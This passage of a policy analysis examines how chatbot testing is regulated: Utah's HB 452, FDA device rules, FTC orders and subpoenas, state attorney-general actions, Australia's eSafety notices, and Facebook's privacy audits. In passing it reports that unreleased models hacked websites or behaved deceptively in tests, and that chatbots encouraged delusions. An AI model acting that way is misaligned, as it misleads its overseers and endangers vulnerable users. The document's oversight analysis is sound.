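The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (HB 452, 2025) took effect on 7 May 2025. Its compulsory part requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI, to label advertisements, and not to sell users' messages or health information. The state's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation of these duties, none of which involves testing.

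Testing comes into the optional part, which creates an affirmative defence. A supplier that proves certain facts can escape liability even if the accusation against it is true. It must show that it:

- wrote a policy that meets the law's requirements, and put it into practice;
- filed the policy with the state;
- kept records of the underlying models, the training data, its privacy practices and its continuing work on safety and accuracy;
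- was following the whole policy at the time of the alleged violation.

The policy must state the chatbot's purpose, abilities and limits, and describe 15 kinds of procedure. One is testing "prior to making the mental health chatbot publicly available and regularly thereafter". Others cover involving licensed therapists in development and review, letting users report harmful conversations, and responding in real time when someone is in acute physical danger. The supplier must also arrange regular, objective safety reviews, but its own staff can do them.

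Legislators did not define "regularly" or require a new test when the chatbot changes. They also gave suppliers a reason to make a vague promise of "periodic" tests, since a supplier that promises monthly tests and misses one could lose the defence.

Suppliers file the policy with the Division of Professional Licensing, while the consumer protection division enforces the compulsory rules. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026) requires the supplier to certify that its policy meets the law and to pay $400. The law does not require the licensing division to check the policy's quality or collect test results. Filing later revisions is optional under the law, but the form makes it compulsory. Filings are generally public records, so a parent could find out how a company intends to test its chatbot but not what the tests found.

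The protection applies only to accusations under two subsections of Utah's professional licensing law, which cover unlawful and unprofessional conduct, such as practising therapy without a licence. It would not stop a family from suing over a death, or the consumer protection division from imposing its fines.

### No more dangerous than a therapist

The tests must aim to ensure that the chatbot's output "poses no greater risk" to a person than therapy with a licensed therapist. This aim is sensible, because therapy has risks too and no chatbot can avoid every failure. But a tester would need to know how often therapy harms people, and HB 452 gives no figure, list of harms or period over which to count them.

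The choice of unit alone can change the result. A 15-year-old who talks to a chatbot every night for three weeks has 21 conversations, while a patient in weekly therapy has three sessions. If each conversation were as risky as a session, the 15-year-old would face about seven times the patient's risk. Chatbot users also differ from therapy patients. Some use a chatbot because they can't get a therapist, and others because their problems are mild, so a simple comparison of outcomes could favour either chatbots or therapists.

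A randomised trial would deal with those differences but would have to be very large. No finite trial can prove that one risk is no greater than another. It can only show that any excess is smaller than some margin, which someone has to choose. If the true risk is p in both groups and the margin is m, a trial with the same 5% and 80% standards as in the earlier comparison of chatbot versions needs this many people in each group:

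n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ m²

Suppose therapy seriously harms one patient in 1,000 and the state would tolerate a chatbot that harmed up to two in 1,000. Then p and m are both 0.001, and the trial needs about 15,700 people in each group. The supplier would have to repeat the trial "regularly", for a product that might change every month.

A supplier could more realistically have therapists and the chatbot write answers to the same simulated patients, then ask clinicians to grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. This would compare the quality of the answers, not patient outcomes. It might be enough for the defence, because HB 452 requires a policy describing testing procedures and does not clearly require proof that the chatbot met the benchmark.

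### A defence without known users

No supplier is publicly known to have filed a policy or relied on the defence. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing has accepted filings since the law took effect, but its web page, *Mental Health Chatbot*, does not name any supplier that has filed. A company may have filed without announcing it, and anyone could ask the division for the record.

ElizaChat, a Utah company that makes a mental health app for teenagers, had already taken another route by signing an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in December 2024. TechBuzz News (2024) reported that the company must have a protocol for referring severe cases to trusted adults, and has 30 days to correct the app if it starts providing therapy that requires a licence. The Utah Department of Commerce's *ElizaChat* describes a phased introduction in participating school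 districts. Such an agreement lets officials set conditions for a particular product, which they cannot do when a company only files a policy, but they have to negotiate each one.

### When software becomes a medical device

Under federal law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. The FDA can infer that intention from a company's claims, the product's design or how the company distributes it, according to the agency's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules on some low-risk devices, such as an app that gives psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day". Most mental health apps reach the public as wellness products, without FDA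 review.

The FDA's outside advisers discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. Their chair said at the start that they would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The FDA instead asked them to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats adults with major depression at home. In progressively riskier versions of the scenario, the chatbot was sold without a prescription, diagnosed its users, covered several conditions and was offered to children.

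The advisers thought such a chatbot could help people who have little access to therapy, especially in rural areas. They worried that it might invent information, perform worse over time, or miss cues that a human therapist would notice. They were more comfortable with it treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. For children, they wanted large trials run by specialists and separate products for each age group.

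According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee also wanted long, high-quality trials run by independent investigators, using new measures alongside existing ones. It doubted that people on a waiting list would make a good comparison group. People in mental health studies often improve on a placebo, so almost any app might look effective compared with no treatment. The FDA's briefing paper describes a better control, a sham app that resembles the real one in everything except the therapy.

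The advisers suggested that a chatbot working alone may have to perform as well as one with human involvement. This standard resembles Utah's benchmark but is easier to test, because the trial provides its own comparison group. The advisers wanted manufacturers to keep collecting the same kinds of evidence after release as in the trials, and to track how the results change. They also wanted the prescriber to see how the patient was using the device, which would give someone outside the company a chance to notice if the patient was getting worse.

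### Approved changes and reports of harm

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

For a therapy chatbot, a plan might allow a new version of the language model if it did at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of long test conversations about suicide. Adding a feature that diagnoses users would fall outside the plan and need its own review. For changes that a chatbot makes automatically, the FDA would look for clear limits, performance monitoring, updated labels and notification if the device departs from its intended function.

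The company and the regulator decide in advance whether a change is substantial, whereas in California the operator first decides this for itself. The plan's usefulness still depends on how good its tests are.

Many mental health apps also run on another company's model, which that company can update. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asked that year how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. The device maker remains responsible for evaluating the finished product.

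Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report certain adverse events and product problems to the FDA. Importers and facilities that use the device, such as hospitals, also have reporting duties, and patients, families and clinicians can report voluntarily. This system works best when someone notices the harm and connects it with the device. A person who becomes more isolated while using a chatbot at home may do neither, and the manufacturer may see only that the person has stopped logging in. Regular testing could reveal faults that no one has reported.

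### The FDA's position in 2026

A health department spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. The agency's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries that month, and none was a generative product for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app company's website.

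The FDA published a discussion paper on 18 August and took comments until 19 October. It proposed judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. It also raised the idea of assessing a generative device's competence somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, through exams, supervision and public reporting. The paper is not guidance, and Covington notes that it does not settle which functions make a product a device. Formal policy could take years. The main guidance documents on AI devices came several years after a similar paper in 2019. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the agency had received hundreds of comments and still planned to develop a policy.

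The most important question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. There is a good case for this with chatbots because some failures appear only after weeks of use. But the first patients would bear more of the risk, and the FDA would depend on manufacturers to find and report problems.

The FDA is already trying a version of this exchange in a pilot called TEMPO. It lets selected manufacturers offer unauthorised devices to patients under a clinician's supervision, within a Medicare payment programme that covers depression and anxiety among other conditions. In return, manufacturers must collect, monitor and report data on how the devices perform, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* suggests interim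 reports, for example every six months, on adverse events and new risks. The agency expects participants to apply for authorisation eventually.

One of the first four participants, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent. Patients may therefore receive generative AI therapy with the FDA's knowledge before it has authorised any. The six-monthly reports would be the closest US device regulation comes to recurring reports on a therapy chatbot, but the pilot is voluntary and takes only about 40 companies. The FDA may also waive its usual rules on informed consent and ethical review for participants, which makes the clinician's supervision more important.

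### A general assistant used as a therapist

MedTech Dive reported that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for mental health. Most of the best-known chatbots are general assistants, and MedTech Dive notes that the FDA does not currently regulate commercial chatbots. People who turn to ChatGPT in a crisis are therefore using a product that no one has reviewed as a medical device.

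Utah's definition could reach further. It covers a chatbot whose conversations resemble those with a therapist if the supplier represents that it can help treat or manage a mental health condition, or if "a reasonable person would believe" that it can. A disclaimer might therefore not be enough to keep a product out. The likely results for four products are:

| Product | Utah's HB 452 | FDA device rules |
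|---|---|---|
| Chatbot sold as a treatment for depression | Covered | Covered |
| Wellness chatbot for everyday stress | Depends on what users would reasonably believe | Usually outside |
| Companion app's character called "Psychologist" | Probably covered | Depends on the evidence of intended use |
| General assistant in which a teenager confides | Usually outside, but open to argument | Outside at present |

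Even if the wider reading is right, the maker of a general assistant has a strong reason not to seek the defence. To file a policy, it must certify that its product is a mental health chatbot. That would make it hard to deny that Utah's compulsory rules apply, and the FDA or a bereaved family's lawyer could also cite the certification.

The 15-year-old would send the same messages whichever app she used. A company that promised to treat her depression would face clinical trials and reporting duties, while one that offered a friendly assistant could avoid both. The rules therefore reward cautious claims, whether or not the chatbots are safe.

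### An incentive or a duty

Utah chose an incentive partly to attract responsible companies. Zach Boyd, who directed the state's AI office, wanted to encourage "good actors" who feared unclear rules, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare*. The defence creates little work for the state, since officials do not have to write test standards, inspect companies or read results. It also lets a small supplier design tests that suit its product.

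The defence helps a supplier only if the state might otherwise accuse it of unlicensed practice, and the supplier can reduce that risk more easily by telling users that the chatbot is not a therapist. Companies that would have tested anyway are the most likely to file a policy. A careless company can ignore the defence, and its users then get no protection from the testing provisions. Utah could make the defence more useful by requiring suppliers to file dated test results with the policy, though this would also make it less attractive to them.

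The FDA's rules are binding, but the agency has not yet authorised a generative chatbot under them. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, said most generative tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" because no company wanted to be the guinea pig. If companies can avoid a strict duty by rewording their claims, it may protect fewer people than a lighter duty based on how people actually use the chatbot. California's definition of a companion chatbot is closer to a use-based approach because it depends on what the chatbot can do.

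Nevada prohibits AI systems from providing mental health care or claiming that they can, with fines of up to $15,000, according to the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. Nevada officials still have to decide when a sympathetic conversation counts as care.

Utah's legislators considered a broader duty in 2026. As introduced, HB 438, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required suppliers of companion chatbots to assess how well their safety protocols worked, allow independent evaluation and report publicly. The bill passed the House but died on 6 March. By then it covered chatbots "primarily marketed for companionship", according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), so the maker of a general assistant could have stayed outside it too.

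## Regulators that demand test records: the United States and Australia

A regulator can obtain a chatbot company's test results even where no law requires tests or audits. Many authorities have general powers to make companies answer questions and hand over documents. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, used its powers to send orders to seven companies in September 2025. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, used similar powers to send notices to four companies that October. US state attorneys general, who enforce their states' consumer laws, first sent a letter and later went to court.

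### The FTC's orders of September 2025

The FTC's orders went to Google's parent company Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC (2025) issued them under section 6(b) of its founding law, which lets it study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. It cited press reports that some companies had released AI companions without adequately evaluating or monitoring their effects on children. One commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, was also concerned by reports that the companies' employees might have warned them, according to The Washington Times (2025).

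The orders define an AI companion as a program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. Unlike California's, this definition does not require a sustained relationship, so general assistants such as ChatGPT clearly fall within it.

Under the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, each company had 45 days to answer in writing and supply documents, and an official had to swear to the answers. Most questions covered the period since January 2022. On testing and monitoring, a company had to disclose:

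- how it tested, red-teamed or audited the product before release, and whether it did so differently for different age groups;
- the measures and thresholds it used to decide whether a version was ready, and the job title of the person who approved it;
- every safeguard it considered or tested, before or after release, and why it rejected any of them;
- how it looked for harm after release, for example with software, human reviewers or a complaint system;
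- each answer from the chatbot that it had linked to harm, and what it did in response;
- documents about concerns that employees or contractors had raised.

No outside tester could discover which safeguards a company had rejected, or why. The FTC's questions would also cover much of what went wrong with ChatGPT's April 2025 update. The FTC asked for research, including A/B tests, on how a product affects the time people spend on it. Its request about employees' concerns could cover the expert testers' doubts about the new model. But the questions about tests before release apply only to new products and to updates with "materially different or improved" features or performance, so OpenAI might have argued that they did not cover such a subtle change.

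The FTC also asked for usage figures that cannot be obtained from a transcript. Companies had to report how many minutes a day typical users and the heaviest users spent on the product, broken down by age, and supply any internal measures of what time of day children used it.

The orders did not require anyone to run a new test. Companies could also ask the FTC's lawyers to narrow the questions, and the public may never learn how much the lawyers narrowed them.

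The FTC did not say when it would publish its findings, and Axios' October 2026 reports on the agency's later investigation mention no findings. A similar FTC study of social media and video companies took nearly four years, from the orders in December 2020 to the staff report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear around June 2029. Readers might not learn from it which company did what, because the FTC reports confidential business information only in aggregated or anonymous form.

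### Subpoenas and demands for testimony in 2026

The FTC opened a separate investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena that helps the government gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, in demands of more than 50 pages each. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

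The request for marketing materials matters because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers while its own tests showed frequent failures, the FTC could accuse it of deception without setting a pass mark for safety. This is less useful against a company that makes few promises, though the FTC could still argue that its conduct was unfair.

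The investigation may not produce much information about users in distress. Curi describes it as one of several government responses to incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The FTC's questions in 2025 were about different issues, children and companionship.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name the companies. Testimony can add a lot to test records. A document might show that a model did badly on a safety test, but investigators may have to question the person who approved the release to learn why it went ahead.

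Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded when CBS News asked about the investigation in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Anthropic has since said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic also warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi's two reports include no reply from OpenAI.

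*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI companies' models. An outside tester's records could give the FTC evidence that the companies did not write. However, companies may become less willing to let outsiders test their models if the testers' notes can end up in a government investigation.

### The president's power over the FTC

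The FTC is now much less independent of the president than Congress intended. The president used to be able to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this limit was unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The president can therefore dismiss commissioners at will.

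President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. The three remaining commissioners, all Republicans, approved the chatbot orders that September. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force. Curi reports that in October 2026 this group announced that AI companies must immediately report and correct safety incidents.

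None of this proves that the investigation is political. OpenAI received the same kind of demand for documents, and the FTC plans to send demands to more organisations, which weakens Curi's claim that the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning about disproportionate scrutiny. Companies can also challenge a demand in court. The greater danger may be that an investigation never starts or quietly ends, because a president could protect a friendly company by dismissing commissioners who pursued it. The public would have little chance of noticing, since the evidence is confidential.

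The ruling also affects any federal body that Congress might create to oversee chatbots. The Congressional Research Service says Congress probably can no longer protect a commission's members from dismissal if the commission can issue binding rules or sue companies. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, but based it on the Fed's distinct history. Congress could instead require a supermajority for important decisions. On a commission divided between the parties, the president's appointees would then need a vote from the other side, but it would also be harder for the commission to act quickly, or at all.

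State attorneys general do not depend on the president. Voters elect them in most states, so they have their own political interests, and an attorney general may choose a case that attracts attention over one that would improve testing.

### A letter from 42 attorneys general

Forty-two attorneys general signed the December 2025 letter, according to PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025). Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) lists the letter's requests for outside audits that state and federal regulators could review, regular assessments of the effects on children, and a public commitment to release safety test results. According to Storyboard18, the auditors would look specifically for sycophantic and delusional answers, and companies would handle mental health incidents much as they handle cybersecurity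 breaches.

The attorneys general also wanted academics and civil society groups to be able to test chatbots before release without retaliation. An outside group with a few days' access in April 2025 could have run the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked. But early access would help only if testers could choose their own questions and had enough time before the release.

The letter warned that chatbots might already be breaking state laws and gave companies until 16 January 2026 to respond, according to The Verge's *State AGs warn Google, Meta, and OpenAI*, which cited Reuters. The letter could not compel an audit, and the companies did not have to answer publicly, so their later conduct is a better guide than their replies. OpenAI was willing to support California's Adam's Law, an audit law that offers regulators and researchers much less than the letter requested.

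Some attorneys general have since sued OpenAI, Florida's in June 2026 and those of eight more states on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

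A lawsuit gives a state much more power than a letter does. Once the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can demand internal test records and question employees under oath, and some of this evidence may become public at trial. A settlement can also impose outside checks for years, as the FTC's privacy orders against Facebook did. But a state usually sues after people have been hurt, and a company that settles early may keep its records private.

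### Australia's questions and the companies' answers

On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent notices to Character Technologies, Chai Research, Chub AI and Glimpse.AI, which makes the companion app Nomi. It asked each company how it had met the Basic Online Safety Expectations from July to September 2025. The Australian government sets these expectations, and a court cannot enforce them directly, but companies must answer the notices. eSafety can seek civil penalties if they don't, and it can publish summaries of their answers.

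eSafety did so in March 2026, only five months after sending the notices. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* names the companies and compares their answers:

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Regularly, on all models in use | Before each release and regularly afterwards | Some models | Some models |
| Staff dedicated to safety | 37 | 6.5 | None | None |
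| When a user mentioned self-harm | Directed the user to help | Did not direct the user to help | Did not direct the user to help | Did not detect it |

All four companies said they used red-teaming, so eSafety learned more by asking what they had changed as a result. Nomi said it had held back models that failed tests on self-harm, and Chai and Character.AI said they had retrained the software that detects harmful content. Chub AI had changed nothing during the three months.

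eSafety also asked how often the companies' safety tools made mistakes. Chub AI didn't know, and Nomi had stopped recording the figures for some tools and never had them for others. Chai described its error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said its methods did not produce an error rate but included measuring "precision and recall". Those are the share of the tool's warnings that are correct and the share of harmful messages it catches, so eSafety could have asked for these figures instead. As it was, the published answers showed which tools each company had but not how well they worked.

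The companies' claims may also be untrue, because eSafety did not test any of the chatbots. It concluded that Chai did not direct users to help when they mentioned self-harm, but its report also includes Chai's statement that a special model gave such users "resources and de-escalation". A few test conversations could have shown what users saw. The report also gives conflicting figures for the share of Nomi's models that had no check for self-harm in their answers, 17% in one place and 83% in another.

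The four companies also account for only a small part of children's chatbot use. In an eSafety survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. Just over half of the children who had used either kind did so for "companion-type purposes", such as seeking advice about their health or talking about their feelings. Many of them must therefore have used general assistants for these purposes, and the makers of those assistants did not receive these notices. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, acknowledged that the two kinds of chatbot were becoming harder to tell apart.

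eSafety is a government regulator, but the law gives its commissioner a separate office. The communications minister appoints the commissioner for up to five years. The government can still influence what eSafety asks, because it writes the expectations on which the notices rest.

### Codes that require testing

Australia has since added binding rules, the Age-Restricted Material Codes, which cover eight parts of the online industry. Most of the codes took effect on 9 March 2026. Companion chatbots must either prevent sexually explicit and other age-restricted content or check users' ages. They must also provide information about crisis and mental health services, according to eSafety.

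The codes, together with Australia's rules on unlawful material, also require regular testing and reviews, with documented results and improvements over time. This duty applies whether or not eSafety asks about testing. But eSafety's summary of the rules doesn't mention a duty to submit the results, so it may still have to request them.

If a company disobeys a direction to comply with the codes, eSafety can ask the Federal Court for a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. Even a small fraction of that would seriously threaten a company like Nomi, which reported having seven staff.

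### What changed, and why

All four companies changed or promised to change their services in Australia:

- Character.AI introduced age checks in early 2026 and stopped offering chat to users under 18;
- Chai ended free access by 8 March 2026 and now requires a paid subscription;
- Nomi strengthened its hidden instructions against encouraging self-harm and promised further age checks;
- Chub AI blocked Australian users from its service.

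eSafety welcomed these steps, but the notices were probably not the only cause. By eSafety's own account, Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, 15 days before the formal notice, though eSafety says this happened while it was in contact with companies about their duties. Character.AI had already faced lawsuits in the United States over harm to children. Chai ended free access the day before the new codes took effect.

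Some of the changes are also easy to evade. Before it left, Chub AI told Australians who searched for certain restricted characters to "use a VPN", which can hide a user's location. A child could use one to get around the block. Requiring a subscription deters children who can't pay, but it doesn't check anyone's age or make the chatbot safer.

Most of these measures keep children away from a product without correcting its behaviour. Keeping children out can be sensible when an app is designed for sexual conversations, but it does not help an adult in crisis. To protect adults, a regulator would have to ask whether the product gave better answers in later tests.

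### Confidential evidence or published answers

The American and Australian powers produce different kinds of evidence:

| | FTC study, 2025 | FTC investigation, 2026 | eSafety notices, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Understand an industry | Prepare for possible legal action | Check companies against government expectations |
| What companies provide | Sworn answers and documents | Documents and testimony | Answers to set questions |
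| What the public sees | Possibly a report without company details | Little, unless the FTC sues or settles | A comparison of named companies |

The FTC can ask for more sensitive material because it keeps what it receives confidential. A company can hand over an employee's warning or a list of its filter's weaknesses without helping competitors or people who want to defeat the filter. Investigators can also compare the documents with what executives tell them. eSafety withholds some details for public safety, but it may publish much of what companies write, so they have a reason to answer cautiously.

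Publication works faster than confidential reporting and does not depend entirely on the regulator. Australian parents could learn within months that Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff. Researchers could test a doubtful answer, such as Chai's, in the app. If the FTC finds a similar contradiction in its confidential records, nobody else can investigate it until the agency acts.

A regulator could combine the two approaches by publishing the main test results and keeping the detailed records confidential. It would also need to test some of the chatbots itself, because even sworn answers may be wrong if a company's own tests are poor. It could start with a few accounts for imaginary users of different ages, or hire a team that already runs long conversations with simulated users.

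Neither regulator has yet required regular reports on companion chatbots. The FTC's orders required a single report, and eSafety chose one-off notices. But section 49(2) of Australia's Online Safety Act lets eSafety require reports at regular intervals. Without a new law, it could ask the same companies for the same test results every six months and see whether their safeguards were improving.

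## How well recurring audits have worked: Facebook's privacy assessments and Gujarat's pollution audits

The new chatbot laws have not yet produced a published audit, but two older schemes have longer records. In 2012 the FTC ordered Facebook to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for twenty years. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high risk of pollution have needed yearly outside audits since 1996. Four economists tested a reformed version of that system in a randomised experiment. In both schemes the company under audit chose and paid its auditor, as operators will in California and large platforms already do in the EU.

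### What Facebook's assessor certified

The FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about how much of their information outside apps could see. To settle the case, Facebook agreed to run a comprehensive privacy programme. It also had to obtain a report on the programme from a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional" within 180 days and then every other year, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011). In letters to people who commented on the settlement, the FTC (2012) called these reports "biennial privacy audits".

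Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. In each report, PwC had to list Facebook's privacy controls and explain how they suited the company's size and activities and met the order's requirements. It then had to certify that the controls worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected.

PwC's first report, which Facebook (2013) sent to the FTC that April, covered six months. PwC's team of 13 spent 15 weeks at Facebook's headquarters and held more than 65 meetings. However, they gave their opinion on a statement by Facebook's management that described the privacy programme in nine points. One point was that Facebook disclosed personal information to outside developers only for purposes it had explained to users, and with their consent. By 2015, 61 controls supported the nine points, according to Facebook (2015).

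PwC therefore measured Facebook against criteria that Facebook had written, and disclaimed responsibility for whether the company obeyed privacy laws. Accountants call this kind of work an attestation. Gray (2018) argues in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* that it can become circular, because managers assert that their programme is reasonable and the assessor relies on that assertion to certify it. Gray, a lawyer who worked at the FTC but wrote in a personal capacity, illustrates the alternative with passwords. An assessor might check that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while a more demanding auditor would try to set a weak one. Compliance audits and behavioural audits of chatbots differ in the same way.

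Besides relying on managers' statements, PwC's staff interviewed employees, observed procedures and inspected documents. But the public versions of the reports omit the details of these tests, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were. Gray points out that in auditors' language a "test" can be as simple as confirming that a company has posted a privacy policy.

### Favourable reports during the Cambridge Analytica affair

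In 2014 an app called "thisisyourdigitallife" collected data about Facebook users, and its developer sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The affair involved the data of 87 million people. Facebook found out in late 2015, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018).

The app collected the data during PwC's second assessment period, and Facebook discovered the sale during the third, which ran from February 2015 to February 2017. PwC gave a favourable opinion both times. In its 2017 report, it found that the privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018), it is unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica, and more than half of the 2017 report's 54 pages are completely blacked out.

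Either PwC, the assessor, did not know about Facebook's worst privacy failure because it depended on the company to disclose it, or PwC knew and decided that the failure was compatible with a clean report. The 2013 report gives user complaints and a check for apps without a working link to a privacy policy as examples of how Facebook watched for misuse by outside apps. A developer who secretly sold users' data could have passed that check by having a working link, and users would have had no reason to complain.

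PwC did find one serious weakness. In 2013 it tested Facebook's partnerships with Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones, and found only "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether these companies followed its rules on users' data (Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018)). PwC still gave a favourable overall opinion. The version of the assessment that the FTC released in June 2018 left out the finding, according to Truthdig's *Facebook Let Smartphone Companies Access Your Private Data*, which cites The New York Times. The public learned of it that November from a letter Facebook had written to a US senator, five and a half years after the FTC received the confidential version.

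The FTC did question the limits of the assessments. In 2015 and again in 2017, it asked whether PwC had examined the effect of companies that Facebook had bought, according to emails obtained by the privacy group EPIC (2018). PwC addressed its 2015 answer to Facebook, "our client", which forwarded it to the FTC. The answer explained that PwC had left out affiliates that still operated independently. Facebook introduced a new control for acquisitions that year, and PwC tested it in the next assessment. The FTC's question may have prompted this improvement, which would be a good argument for having an oversight body read the reports closely. The order made such close reading less likely, because Gray notes that Facebook had to hand over its two-yearly assessments only when the FTC asked for them.

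In July 2019 the US government accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order in three ways. According to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order*, one was failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. PwC had given that programme favourable reports in 2013, 2015 and 2017.

Google's assessments had similar gaps. Gray found that the public version of the first report did not mention Google's tracking of people using Apple's Safari browser, although the FTC was investigating that tracking for the same period. Google later paid more than $22 million to settle the case.

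### In defence of a limited task

PwC's defenders can reasonably reply that it did the job the order described. "Reasonable assurance" is not a guarantee, and the firm stated what it had not examined. The sale to Cambridge Analytica, which broke Facebook's rules, took place outside the company, so a team that sampled Facebook's internal controls had little chance of seeing it.

The assessments also spared the FTC, a small agency, the cost of monitoring some of the world's largest companies. An FTC spokeswoman said in 2018 that the agency could "effectively and efficiently" enforce its orders, according to the Daily Herald's *Facebook's handpicked watchdogs gave it high marks for privacy*. William Kovacic, a former commissioner, said the country had been trying to do the job "on the cheap".

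Gray writes that a well-designed and sufficiently detailed attestation would look very much like an audit. In Gray's view, an assessor of Facebook or Google should have traced where users' data went, checked whether people understood what they had agreed to, and compared the company's conduct with its executives' public promises.

This defence clears PwC of much of the blame, but the scheme still fell short. The FTC had told the public to expect audits that would monitor compliance with the order, and the reports could not justify that much confidence. A weak certificate can also do harm by helping a company defend itself. In a case about another company, the FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued that the agency should not fault a firm's data security after an outside assessor had approved it. A chatbot operator sued over a child's death could make the same argument, even if its auditor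 had never tested the chatbot.

### The 2019 order

The government settled with Facebook for a $5 billion penalty and a much stricter order, which the FTC (2019) announced in July of that year:

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Facebook chose, with FTC approval | Facebook proposes, and the FTC can approve or remove |
| Evidence | Largely management's statement and the company's own criteria | The assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing |
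| Board of directors | No special role | An independent privacy committee receives the assessor's reports |
| Executives | No regular certification | Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers certify compliance every quarter and every year |

Only the board's committee can remove the compliance officers, so Zuckerberg cannot dismiss one who reports problems. Anyone who makes a false certification risks civil and criminal penalties.

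The consulting firm Protiviti wrote the first report under the new order, a 230-page document covering the six months to April 2021. Protiviti found "gaps and weaknesses" that required "substantial additional work", according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, stressed the progress instead. He wrote in the cover letter to the FTC that the report confirmed the order had been "a watershed moment" for Facebook and had led to substantial investment. He wrote publicly in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) that the agreement had already improved almost every part of the company's privacy work.

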